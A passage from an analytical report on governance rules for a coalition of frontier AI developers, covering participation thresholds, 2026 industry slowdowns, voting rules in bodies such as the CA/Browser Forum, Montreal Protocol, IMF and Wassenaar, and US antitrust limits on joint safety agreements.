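| Four | Four | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Five | Five | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Six | All six | 3 | – | 18 |

A minimum of six gives the highest total and prevents free-riding, but it also lets any developer block the agreement by refusing to join. If Fir refuses, the other five lose 3 each, so Fir could demand up to 15 for signing. This is the same holdout problem as under unanimity, although here the six are deciding whether to take part rather than voting on a text.

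With a minimum of four signatures, the agreement may never start. Everyone would rather be one of the two outsiders, so all six may wait for the others to sign, and the first signature achieves nothing on its own.

The best minimum also depends on how often developers refuse for reasons outside the game, such as a new chief executive who dislikes the idea. At the 5% refusal rate used earlier, a minimum of six fails about a quarter of the time, so it produces only 13.2 on average. A minimum of five produces 14.5 if the spare developer steps in when another refuses. Six is better only if the refusal rate is below about 3%.

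A high minimum also makes secret cheating more attractive than leaving. Under a minimum of six, Fir gets 3 if it complies and 0 if it openly leaves. It gets 5 if it signs but does nothing and nobody notices. If discovery would end the agreement, Fir gains from cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 40%. An agreement with a minimum-participation rule therefore needs inspections more than an ordinary agreement does.

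### Barrett and self-enforcing agreements

A threat to cancel the agreement if anyone leaves holds the six together, but if Fir left, the other five would want to carry on. They would get 2 each by ignoring their own rule and 0 by cancelling. Fir can foresee this, leave, and collect 5. Elm can then reason the same way, since the remaining four would still get 1 each without it. The departures stop when four signers remain, because three would get nothing from continuing.

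The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No authority can force a country to sign or comply, so an agreement lasts only if no signer gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett assumes that all countries are identical, that the signers choose their pollution cuts to maximise their joint benefit, and that each outsider does what is best for itself. If a signer leaves, the remaining signers cut pollution less, but only as far as suits them. He concludes that a large coalition can hold only when cooperation would add little to what countries achieve separately.

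In a simple case of his model, each country's benefit equals the total cut, and its cost is half the square of its own cut. A country acting alone then cuts 1, and each of k signers cuts k. With six countries, three sign. Each signer gets a net benefit of 7.5, the same as it would get by leaving, while an outsider gets 11.5 and would get only 10 by joining. The agreement captures about 32% of the gain from full cooperation. With twenty countries, three still sign, and the share falls to 3%.

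Later economists questioned how the remaining signers would react to a departure. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that if some countries left, the rest would stop cooperating. Full participation can then hold if countries that would otherwise lose are compensated. But this relies on a threat to stop cooperating, which the five developers would prefer not to carry out.

In the model of Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice (2009), countries choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign. They found that countries would adopt a binding minimum, with support from some that meant to stay outside, and that only some countries would then sign. An outsider in the six-developer game also has reason to support a minimum, since it gets 4 under a minimum of four but nothing without one. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) are more optimistic about participation.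 In their model, an agreement cannot regulate investment in clean technology, and a small coalition will commit only for a short time. The threat of a short agreement is therefore credible, and a country may join to secure a longer one.

These models fit AI developers imperfectly because the companies are not identical and compete for customers in a way that countries cutting pollution mostly do not. Suppose every outsider also takes business worth 1 from each signer. With four signers and two outsiders, each signer gets 1 − 2 = −1, so a minimum of four no longer works. With five signers and one outsider, each signer would still get 1. Competition can therefore raise the number of developers an agreement needs and reduce the number of refusals it can survive.

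### Who slowed down in 2026

In June 2026 both leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, argued against leaving restraint to one company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic said a pause by a single developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories and rules for what would start and end it and who would oversee it. OpenAI wrote that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

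On 12 September, the leaders of four developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. After Dario Amodei's essay appeared, Musk posted that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposals were just a bid for regulation that favoured them, or an election-season stunt.

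OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation later that month. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident or well-founded concern. Anthropic wanted to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment standards first. It moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring, and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

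In the posts that Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis don't promise any delay at their own companies. A company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace in general, particularly if it expects the details to take months to work out.

The simplest version of the participation game predicts that no developer will slow down alone, but two did. The most likely explanation is that restraint also has private benefits. A company that secures its weights is less likely to lose them, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff. If those benefits were worth 2.5 to a developer, restraint would be worthwhile even if nobody else joined, since 1 + 2.5 is more than 3. Investors did not obviously object to Anthropic's delay. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8%, though a newly listed company's share price can rise for many reasons.

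Private benefits are more likely to outweigh the burden of a six-week delay than that of a year-long one. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its September pause supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test, especially if its safeguards are not ready and its rivals are still training.

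## How have consensus rules worked in other bodies?

Frontier developers have no voting record, but other bodies have voted for decades on changes that some members opposed. Their founding texts and voting records show what members do when a rule lets some of them stop a change the rest want. None closely matches a group of six rival AI companies. The nearest is a forum where technology companies write security rules for the web.

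### Browser makers and certificate issuers

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a small file used to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate issuers provide these files, and browser makers such as Apple, Google and Mozilla decide which issuers their software trusts. Issuers and browser makers write common rules for certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body with no regulatory power over its members.

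Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and half plus one of the votes cast by browser makers. Either group can therefore stop a change that the other supports unanimously. Abstentions do not count. Each organisation has one vote whatever its size, and its affiliates have none.

The procedure can be quick, with a minimum of seven days for discussion and seven for voting. A patent review of 30 or 60 days follows. If even one member gives notice during the review that it is withholding a relevant patent, the vote becomes void. The sponsors must then wait for a patent group's conclusions and win a second vote.

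Members of the CA/Browser Forum argued for years about how long a website's certificate should last. A short lifetime limits the harm from a certificate that is wrong or out of date, but website owners have to replace it more often. In February 2017, members voted on a proposal to cut the maximum from about three years to one. One issuer voted for it, 24 voted against and three abstained, while the browser makers split two to two (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 185*, 2017). A milder limit of 825 days passed the next month with no votes against, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22*.

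Google proposed the one-year limit again in 2019. Its main argument was about how slowly mistakes disappeared. An issuer could reuse its checks on a site for up to 825 days, then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a faulty check could matter for four and a half years. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour. Among issuers, 11 voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained, so the proposal had 35% of the issuers' votes and was ten short of two-thirds. (The results page for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) also contains a line stating that the issuers' requirement was met. The count and the announced failure both contradict it.)

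Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained why his company, the certificate issuer Entrust Datacard, voted no. He wrote that the sponsors had provided no comprehensive security analysis and that customers disliked the idea. In a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, 81% of the customers who replied opposed the ballot, and 70% had no automatic way to replace certificates. The issuers were partly defending customers who had no vote, though they also had a commercial reason not to annoy them.

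Five months after the vote, Apple announced at a Forum meeting that it would enforce the limit itself. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record the decision and Google's support for it. From 1 September, Apple's software would reject any newly issued certificate with a lifetime above 398 days, so issuers could hardly sell longer ones, which would fail on every iPhone. The limit covered issuers whose credentials come preinstalled on Apple's devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans*. Some feared a further penalty, and Santoni (2020) wrote in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* that issuers understood Apple would treat longer certificates as a violation of its policy for trusted issuers. Santoni asked Apple to state this publicly.

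The Forum then added the browser makers' separate requirements to the shared rules, through a package Google proposed in July 2020. Issuers approved it by 15 votes to four and browser makers by five to none, with one abstention in each group, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020). Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, confirms that the package included the "controversial" 398-day limit. His organisation, the issuer HARICA, voted yes, but he added that the vote did not change the Forum's agreed scope.

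Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019 voted yes in 2020, and all four that voted no in 2020 had also done so in 2019. The package contained many other changes, so a yes was not necessarily a vote for shorter certificate lifetimes. But Apple had changed what would happen if the ballot failed, so issuers could no longer preserve the longer lifetime by blocking it. Blocking it would only have left them with a common text that omitted rules they had to follow anyway. Sectigo's *Root Causes 486*, a podcast from an issuer that had backed the 2019 ballot, gives the same sequence: the ballot stalled, Apple acted, Chrome and Mozilla followed, and the Forum passed the limit.

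In April 2025, the Forum approved a much bigger reduction, to 47 days by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records votes in favour from 25 issuers and all four browser makers that voted. Five issuers abstained and none voted against. At least six of the issuers that had opposed one-year certificates in 2019 voted for the 47-day limit, and three others abstained.

The sponsors had made agreement easier. Apple wrote the proposal, but Sectigo, a certificate issuer, endorsed it alongside Google and Mozilla. Discussion ran for nine weeks, and the limits fall in stages so that the Forum can change course if problems arise. SSL.com, another issuer, has used a maximum of 198 days since March 2026 and expects 100-day certificates from March 2027, according to its updated notice *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. The issuers also knew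 from 2020 that a browser maker could impose a limit alone. The vote count doesn't show how much that knowledge influenced the result and how much a better proposal did.

Browser makers can also block proposals. In another 2017 vote, 24 issuers supported a proposal and none opposed it, but it would have failed without Microsoft's vote because only one other browser maker supported it. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Voting* recounts that a Microsoft employee had voted yes from an address that was not on the Forum's mailing list, so almost nobody received the vote.

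The Forum resembles a group of frontier developers in that its members are private companies, many of them direct competitors, and they write technical security rules that go out of date. The main difference is that browser makers control access to the issuers' customers, while Alder cannot stop Fir's model from working on everyone's phone. A cloud provider or an app store might have similar control over developers, and if one joined the group, its vote would probably matter less than its ability to cut others off. The browser makers also voted for work that fell mainly on issuers and website owners, whereas six developers voting on a two-week test would all have to run it themselves.

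### The Montreal Protocol

Apple got around a refusal after it happened, whereas the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, decided beforehand which changes could bind a country that opposed them.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an "adjustment" to cut the permitted production or consumption of chemicals already on the treaty's list. They must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

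Adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty requires an amendment. The parties can adopt this too by a two-thirds vote, under a rule in the treaty's parent convention (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). But each country must then ratify the amendment through its own procedures, and a country that doesn't ratify it isn't bound by it.

The parties used both routes at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. The adjustments bound every party, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes, and took effect ten months later, in September 1993. The amendment took effect in June 1994, and only for countries that had ratified it. In 1997 the parties noted that many of them had yet to ratify either this amendment or the one agreed in London in 1990, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/10*. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

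The parties have also changed who can block an adjustment. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the biggest users could together block a change. An amendment text from UNEP replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties. This gave developing countries a collective veto, even though they used much less of the chemicals.

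In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the power to outvote a country remains untested. The record doesn't show whether the possibility of a vote encouraged reluctant countries to settle, or whether they would have settled anyway because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, which made agreement easier.

Some changes were slow even under a two-thirds rule. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the chemicals the treaty had banned. They do little damage to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment on HFCs in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. India and several Gulf states resisted formal negotiations for years, partly because of the price of alternatives and their performance in hot climates. The parties did not agree on the Kigali Amendment, which gave developing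 countries later deadlines, until October 2016. It took effect in 2019 for countries that had ratified it. Outvoting India in 2012 would have achieved little, since India could have declined to ratify.

Six developers could copy the ozone treaty's distinction between adjustments and amendments. Raising the pass mark on the 500 prompts from 480 to 490 would be an adjustment, binding on all six, while the two-week test would be an amendment, binding only on those who accepted it. Fir would then have a reason to argue that any change it disliked was an amendment. The developers would also lack some of the incentives that kept countries in the treaty, which restricts trade with outsiders and pays developing countries for much of the work of complying.

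### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it contributes. To amend the Fund's Articles of Agreement, three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, must generally accept the change. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block an amendment alone.

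The founders set this approval threshold at 80%. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised it to 85%, as the American share of the votes was declining towards 20%. A member whose veto depends on its share of the votes can lose that veto as other members grow. The United States, the IMF's largest member, avoided this by getting the threshold raised while it still had enough votes to insist. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together hold about 14%, just too little to block a change on their own.

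In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled quotas and moved more than 6% of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. The quota increase could not take effect until members had also accepted an amendment on how the executive board is chosen. The governors hoped to finish by October 2012. Most members accepted, but the US Congress did not approve American participation until December 2015. The amendment took effect in January 2016, more than three years late.

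The US government had supported the reform from the start. A member can therefore agree to a change in negotiations and still block it because someone at home refuses. Fir's chief executive might vote for a new test and then find that the board, a large investor or a regulator objects.

The IMF kept operating while it waited, relying more on temporary loans from its members. These loans provided money but left voting shares unchanged. In 2014 the five emerging economies agreed on a $100 billion reserve arrangement of their own. They had other motives, but the delay gave them an obvious argument for it.

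The IMF is a useful comparison for AI developers mainly because its members have unequal votes. If votes were based on fees, Alder could have a veto, as the United States does in the IMF, and could protect it by asking for a higher approval threshold before new members joined. The IMF is otherwise a poor match, since its members are nearly all the world's states, and most do not compete for the Fund's business.

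### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on civilian technology with military uses. It began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Japan and most EU countries. The members decide everything by consensus, but their decisions have no legal force of their own. Each member applies the common control lists through its national law and decides for itself which exports to license.

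For many years this worked well enough for the members to revise the technical lists annually. But agreeing on wording did not guarantee prompt action. In December 2013 the members agreed to control certain software used to break into computers. Security researchers in the United States objected that the wording could cover tools they needed to find and fix weaknesses. The members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States did not publish its own rule until October 2021.

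After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, members largely stopped agreeing on significant new controls. Russia could block restrictions on technology it wanted, as well as restrictions its opponents considered urgent. The other members could not vote Russia out, because creating an expulsion procedure would have required its consent.

Several Wassenaar members adopted export controls separately. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. Spain, France, Britain and Canada adopted national controls in 2023 and 2024 that covered technologies such as quantum computers. The United States issued similar controls in September 2024 and let exporters send many of the items without a licence to countries that had introduced equivalent controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU's common control list that had not been added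 to Wassenaar's list because consensus was blocked.

The countries that wanted stricter controls got many of them, perhaps two years later than if Russia had agreed. Their separate national lists can differ in wording and timing, which makes compliance harder for exporters and leaves gaps for buyers to exploit. Countries outside the like-minded group also have less reason to copy a national list than one that 42 states have endorsed.

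Of the five bodies, Wassenaar may have rules most like the commitments AI developers would need to update. Its lists cover fast-moving technology, a member that adopts a control alone can lose sales to a rival, and the members write the rules together but carry them out separately. Russia's position is more extreme than any developer's is likely to be, because Russia is at war with a country that other members support. Fir may want to catch up with the other five developers, but it has no comparable conflict with them.

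### Bonds that one creditor could hold up

Governments borrow by selling bonds, and sometimes they cannot repay. The standard terms for international bonds issued under New York law used to require the consent of every affected holder to reduce payments, so each creditor could veto a cut to its own claim. Bonds under English law commonly allowed a majority of holders to bind the rest.

Argentina's debt restructuring showed how costly a unanimity requirement could be. The country stopped paying much of its debt in December 2001 and offered creditors new bonds worth far less. By 2010, holders of about 93% of the debt had accepted. The remaining creditors, including the fund NML Capital, demanded full payment and sued in New York. In 2012 a judge there barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted unless it also paid the holdouts. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with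 most of the holdouts in 2016 for several billion dollars.

By then the market had started to change the rule. After Argentina's first default, IMF staff proposed an international bankruptcy procedure for states. This would have required amending the IMF's articles, which needed the consent of the United States, but the United States preferred to put new terms in the bonds. In February 2003 Mexico issued bonds under New York law that let holders of 75% of an issue change the payment terms for everyone. These terms, called collective action clauses, became normal in new bonds of this kind within about a year.

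The clauses did not apply to bonds that investors already held, because adding one to an old bond would have needed the same unanimous consent. Governments had to wait for the old bonds to mature or persuade holders to exchange them. In 2000, Ecuador made refusing an exchange less attractive. Creditors who accepted its offer also voted, as they exchanged their bonds, to strip the old ones of terms that a majority could change.

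Most of Greece's bonds were under Greek law, so in February 2012 its parliament was able to pass a law that let a two-thirds majority, counted across all those bonds together, bind every holder. The restructuring was complete within a few months. But holders of bonds under foreign law still voted separately on each issue, and investors who bought enough of a small issue could block the change to it. Greece paid the remaining holdouts in full on roughly €6 billion of bonds.

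An industry body, the International Capital Market Association, responded in 2014 with model clauses that count votes across many bond issues. Argentina used clauses of this type in 2020 to restructure $65 billion of debt in a little over four months from the first offer. Holders of about 93.5% of the debt accepted, and the clauses extended the deal to 99%. But large investors could still block a deal by forming groups with enough votes, and these groups got the offer raised from around 40 cents on the dollar to about 55.

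Collective action clauses, which allow a bond's terms to be changed without every bondholder's consent, could raise borrowing costs if investors charged more for giving up their veto. Eichengreen and Mody (2004), in *Do Collective Action Clauses Raise Borrowing Costs?*, found that the clauses lowered costs for more creditworthy borrowers and raised them for less creditworthy ones. Investors seemed to value easier changes when they trusted the borrower and fear them when they did not. A careful developer might similarly accept majority amendment with five partners if it trusted them, but insist on a veto if it did not.

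Bondholders are otherwise unlike AI developers. They number in the thousands, they can sell their claims, and a holdout wants more money from the borrower rather than an advantage over the other holders.

### Does majority voting make decisions faster?

Argentina needed 14 years to restructure its debt under one rule and four months under another, but the two restructurings also differed in many other ways, including the government, the lenders and the size of the losses. A better test would compare many decisions by the same body under different rules. The EU's Council, where national ministers vote on laws, allows this comparison because the treaties require unanimity for some subjects and a qualified majority for others.

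In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, Schulz and König (2000) studied how long European Commission proposals from 1984 to 1995 took to become law. Treaty reforms during that period moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting. They estimated that majority voting made a pending proposal more likely to be adopted at any given time, while a larger role for the European Parliament made adoption less likely.

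For example, a hypothetical proposal with a 4% chance of adoption each month under unanimity would take 25 months on average. If majority voting raised the chance to 6%, the average would fall to about 17 months. The gain would disappear if the same reform also gave another body a right to delay adoption, which is roughly what happened when the EU strengthened its parliament.

The study is much stronger evidence than a single deadlock, but it does not completely isolate the effect of the voting rule. Governments kept unanimity for sensitive subjects such as tax, which would probably take longer under any rule, and this exaggerates the benefit of majority voting. The Commission may also avoid proposing laws that it expects one government to veto. Those laws would be missing from the data, which would hide some of the benefit.

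Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-Making*, criticised earlier research for assuming that each influence on the speed of decisions stays constant however long a proposal has been waiting. For instance, majority voting might speed up an ordinary proposal in its first year but do little for one that has been stuck for five years. The size of majority voting's effect is therefore less certain than its direction. It is also unclear how well the effect would carry over to six companies, since EU ministers meet constantly and can trade support across hundreds of laws.

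A vote can also fail to settle a dispute. The CA/Browser Forum minutes from Bratislava describe a long disagreement over the charter of a working group on secure email. The members concluded that they would not reach consensus and put the charter to a ballot, where it failed. They were still discussing the objections, some of them from Apple, at the next meeting.

### What the cases have in common

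| Body | What a change needs | Disputed change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA/Browser Forum | Two-thirds of issuers' votes and half plus one of browser makers' votes | One-year certificates | Nearly three and a half years from the first failed ballot |
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus or a two-thirds vote, then ratification for amendments | Limits on HFCs | Seven years from proposal to agreement |
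| IMF | Three-fifths of members with 85% of votes | Board reform, on which new quotas depended | Five years from approval to taking effect |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Consensus | Controls on new technologies after 2022 | Members began acting separately in 2023 |
| Bonds under New York law | Formerly every affected holder, now usually a large majority | Argentina's debt reductions | Over 14 years under the old terms, about four months under the new |

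When a change stalled, members that could act outside the vote usually did. Apple used its control over iPhones, the United States and its allies used national export law, and Greece changed its own law. This worked best where the party that refused could not ignore the result. Issuers had to follow Apple's limit, so they soon voted it into the common rules. Russia had no need to adopt the new American controls, and the common list lagged behind them. Emerging economies had less power outside the IMF and waited five years for the votes they had been promised.

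The cases differ in how hard it was to change the voting rule itself. Bondholders with a veto kept it until their bonds matured or someone found a way to bypass them, and the United States had its veto strengthened. But within three years of signing the treaty, the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed the majority needed for adjustments.

A looser rule does not reliably lead to faster decisions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took seven years to agree on an amendment covering HFCs, although two-thirds of them could have adopted one at any time. Wassenaar's members, by contrast, updated their control lists by consensus every year before 2022. Those updates stalled after Russia's relations with the other members changed, though the consensus rule stayed the same.

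All of these comparisons have a selection problem, because deadlocks attract lawsuits, news reports and academic studies, and quiet agreement does not. In the CA/Browser Forum, a collection of minor corrections passed in January 2025 with 30 issuers and four browser makers in favour and nobody against (*Ballot SC083v3*, 2025). That September, a ballot to phase out an old technical practice passed with 29 issuers and three browser makers in favour, again with nobody against (*Ballot SC-092*, 2025). In February 2026, Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers to vote on another clean-up, so either could have blocked it, but both voted yes, as did all 24 issuers (*Ballot SC095v3*, 2026).

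Three routine ballots do not establish how often the Forum agrees, but they do show that members can hold a veto without using it. Voting records also miss deadlocks in which a member expects a refusal and never makes its proposal. Counting only recorded votes would therefore understate deadlock under a consensus rule, while counting only famous disputes would overstate it. Members discuss proposals on the Forum's public mailing lists before voting, so a count based on those lists would be fairer because it could include proposals that their sponsors dropped.

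## What does competition law require when rivals vote on safety rules?

Certificate issuers compete while voting on rules for the certificates they all sell, and AI developers that voted on safety tests would be in the same position. Such a vote can make products safer, keep a rival's product off the market, or both. US law lets victims of an illegal agreement between competitors sue for three times their losses. A developer therefore has to consider the legal risk before it votes, and one that dislikes a proposal can cite that risk as a reason to refuse.

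### When is it illegal to slow down together?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between rivals, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts apply it in two ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts will not consider any justification for them. An agreement between rivals simply to produce less is usually illegal per se.

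A joint pause in AI development could also be illegal per se. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in a 1984 case about college football that limits on output are "ordinarily condemned" per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed rules, but it still struck down the limits on televised games.

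Suppose Alder asks the six developers to vote on three changes. The first would have them warn each other about new ways to trick a model into giving dangerous help, which carries little legal risk as long as they do not also discuss prices or release plans. The second is the two-week test, which a court would probably treat as a safety standard and judge under the rule of reason. The third would cap the computing power each developer may use for training next year, which a court could easily see as a plain restriction on output.

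The legal risk also depends on how firmly developers commit to acting together. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells the others, which then pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among all of them is much riskier. If each has a separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they have a better defence, but one company's failed test still stops another company's product.

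An amendment rule makes an agreement easy to prove. If the six sign a charter that obliges them to follow the result of a vote, a plaintiff can produce the charter as evidence. Felstead notes that pauses have the same problem, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective are also evidence of what the rivals agreed.

Voting inside a new organisation would not exempt the developers from competition law. In 2010, the Supreme Court held that American football teams were still separate competitors when they licensed their trademarks through a company they jointly owned. Encouragement from officials would not exempt the developers either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Court said that government employees' tacit approval of a scheme gave it no immunity. The companies that meet administration officials about the White House accord therefore cannot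 assume that an official's presence makes their decisions legal.

### How steel companies packed a vote

The best-known case about a rigged safety vote is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members included companies, insurers, firefighters and government representatives, published an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted into law. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to approve plastic as well.

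After one of the association's expert panels agreed, the change needed only a simple majority of the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and their sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no.

They recruited 230 people, including the wife of a sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership fees and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted no, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them.

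Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and found that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also concluded that Allied Tube had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded $3.8 million in damages before tripling.

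Allied Tube's defence relied on *Noerr*, a 1961 case that lets companies lobby the government together, even for a law that would harm their competitors. Allied Tube argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying because governments routinely copied it. The trial judge agreed and set the verdict aside, but an appeals court restored the verdict.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, with two justices dissenting. It held that the association was not equivalent to a legislature, because it was a private body whose members included companies that stood to gain from restraining competition. Following the association's rules did not by itself make Allied Tube's conduct lawful, because an association cannot legitimise its members' anticompetitive conduct by adopting rules with inadequate safeguards.

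The decision left companies free to oppose a product on safety grounds. Allied Tube could have presented scientific evidence at the meeting or lobbied the governments that adopted the code. Likewise, the six AI developers could jointly ask Congress to require the two-week test. They would face more legal risk if four of them adopted the test mainly to delay Fir, even if those four also sincerely believed in the test.

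Majority voting probably made the case easier to prove. The steel companies had to recruit and coordinate voters, and this was the agreement that Section 1 requires. If Allied Tube had held a veto, it could have blocked plastic conduit alone, and Indian Head would have needed another theory, perhaps that the charter giving competitors a veto was itself the illegal agreement. A veto can therefore protect Fir from a hostile majority but also make it harder to challenge a company that uses its veto to exclude a rival.

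Competitors can also block a product without a vote by influencing how a safety standard is interpreted. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) discusses *Hydrolevel*, a 1982 case about a boiler safety device. People connected with a competitor of the device's maker used their positions in an engineering society to obtain an interpretation of the society's safety code that was unfavourable to the device. The competitor's sales staff then showed the interpretation to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards authority that issued official interpretations would face the same risk if it let one developer's employees write an interpretation condemning another developer's model.

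### Is safety a defence?

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), decided ten years before *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a society's ethics rule that banned competitive bidding. The rule barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, according to LSD.law, a case-summary site. The society argued that price competition would lead to deceptively low bids and shoddy work, endangering the public.

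The Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court applying the rule of reason asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good. The Court added that many ordinary goods can cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous ones would effectively repeal the Act.

Safety can still matter where it helps competition. A developer defending the two-week test could argue that a common test may help customers compare models and give them a reason to trust a small developer they have never heard of. Courts count both as benefits to competition. The case for pacing is much closer to the engineers' argument, because its supporters claim that the race between developers is itself dangerous. That may be true, but the Court refused to consider that sort of claim.

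Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. He doubts this would reassure a company's lawyers, who would face years of litigation before they knew how the court would rule.

Agreements about pace can also delay safety improvements. In 1969, the US government accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, including by setting common dates for installing new equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. If six AI developers agreed to introduce a safeguard in September and one of them, Cedar, had it ready in March, making Cedar wait would hurt both competition and safety. A shared commitment is legally safer, and probably better, if it sets only a minimum.

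### What counts as a fair procedure?

Private bodies write a large share of American technical standards. According to Hovenkamp, about 600 such bodies operate in the United States, and courts nearly always approve standards produced by a reasonable process. In *Eliason*, a case about commercial refrigerators, the court required a challenger to show either discrimination in favour of its competitors or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

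Two documents describe in detail what a reasonable process involves. One is the Essential Requirements of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies. The other is Circular A-119, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies when to use private standards instead of writing their own. Both call for openness, a balance of interests, appeals and consensus. Under both, consensus need not be unanimous. ANSI's usual test is that a majority of members must vote and two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Members must also consider every objection and try to resolve it.

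The table applies these safeguards to a body in which three to six frontier developers hold all the votes.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Would the developers' body meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Everyone directly and materially affected can take part, without undue cost | No, if only frontier developers can join |
| Balance | For safety standards, ANSI's usual limit is one-third of the seats for any one interest group | No, because developers hold every seat |
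| No dominance | Nobody's superior strength or leverage shuts out fair consideration of other views | Probably not, especially if founders have vetoes |
| Appeals | Anyone affected can get an impartial hearing on a complaint about procedure | Yes, if people from outside the companies hear appeals |
| Consensus | More than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity | Yes, with two votes out of three or four out of six |

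Balance would be the hardest problem to fix. If the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI kept one vote each, the one-third limit would require at least six other voters, perhaps three business customers and three independent researchers. If a change needed two-thirds of the votes cast and everyone voted, six of the nine votes would be enough, so the six outsiders could pass a change that all three developers opposed. If one outsider missed the vote, a change would need six of eight votes, and the three developers could block it. A body with six developers would need at least twelve outsiders.

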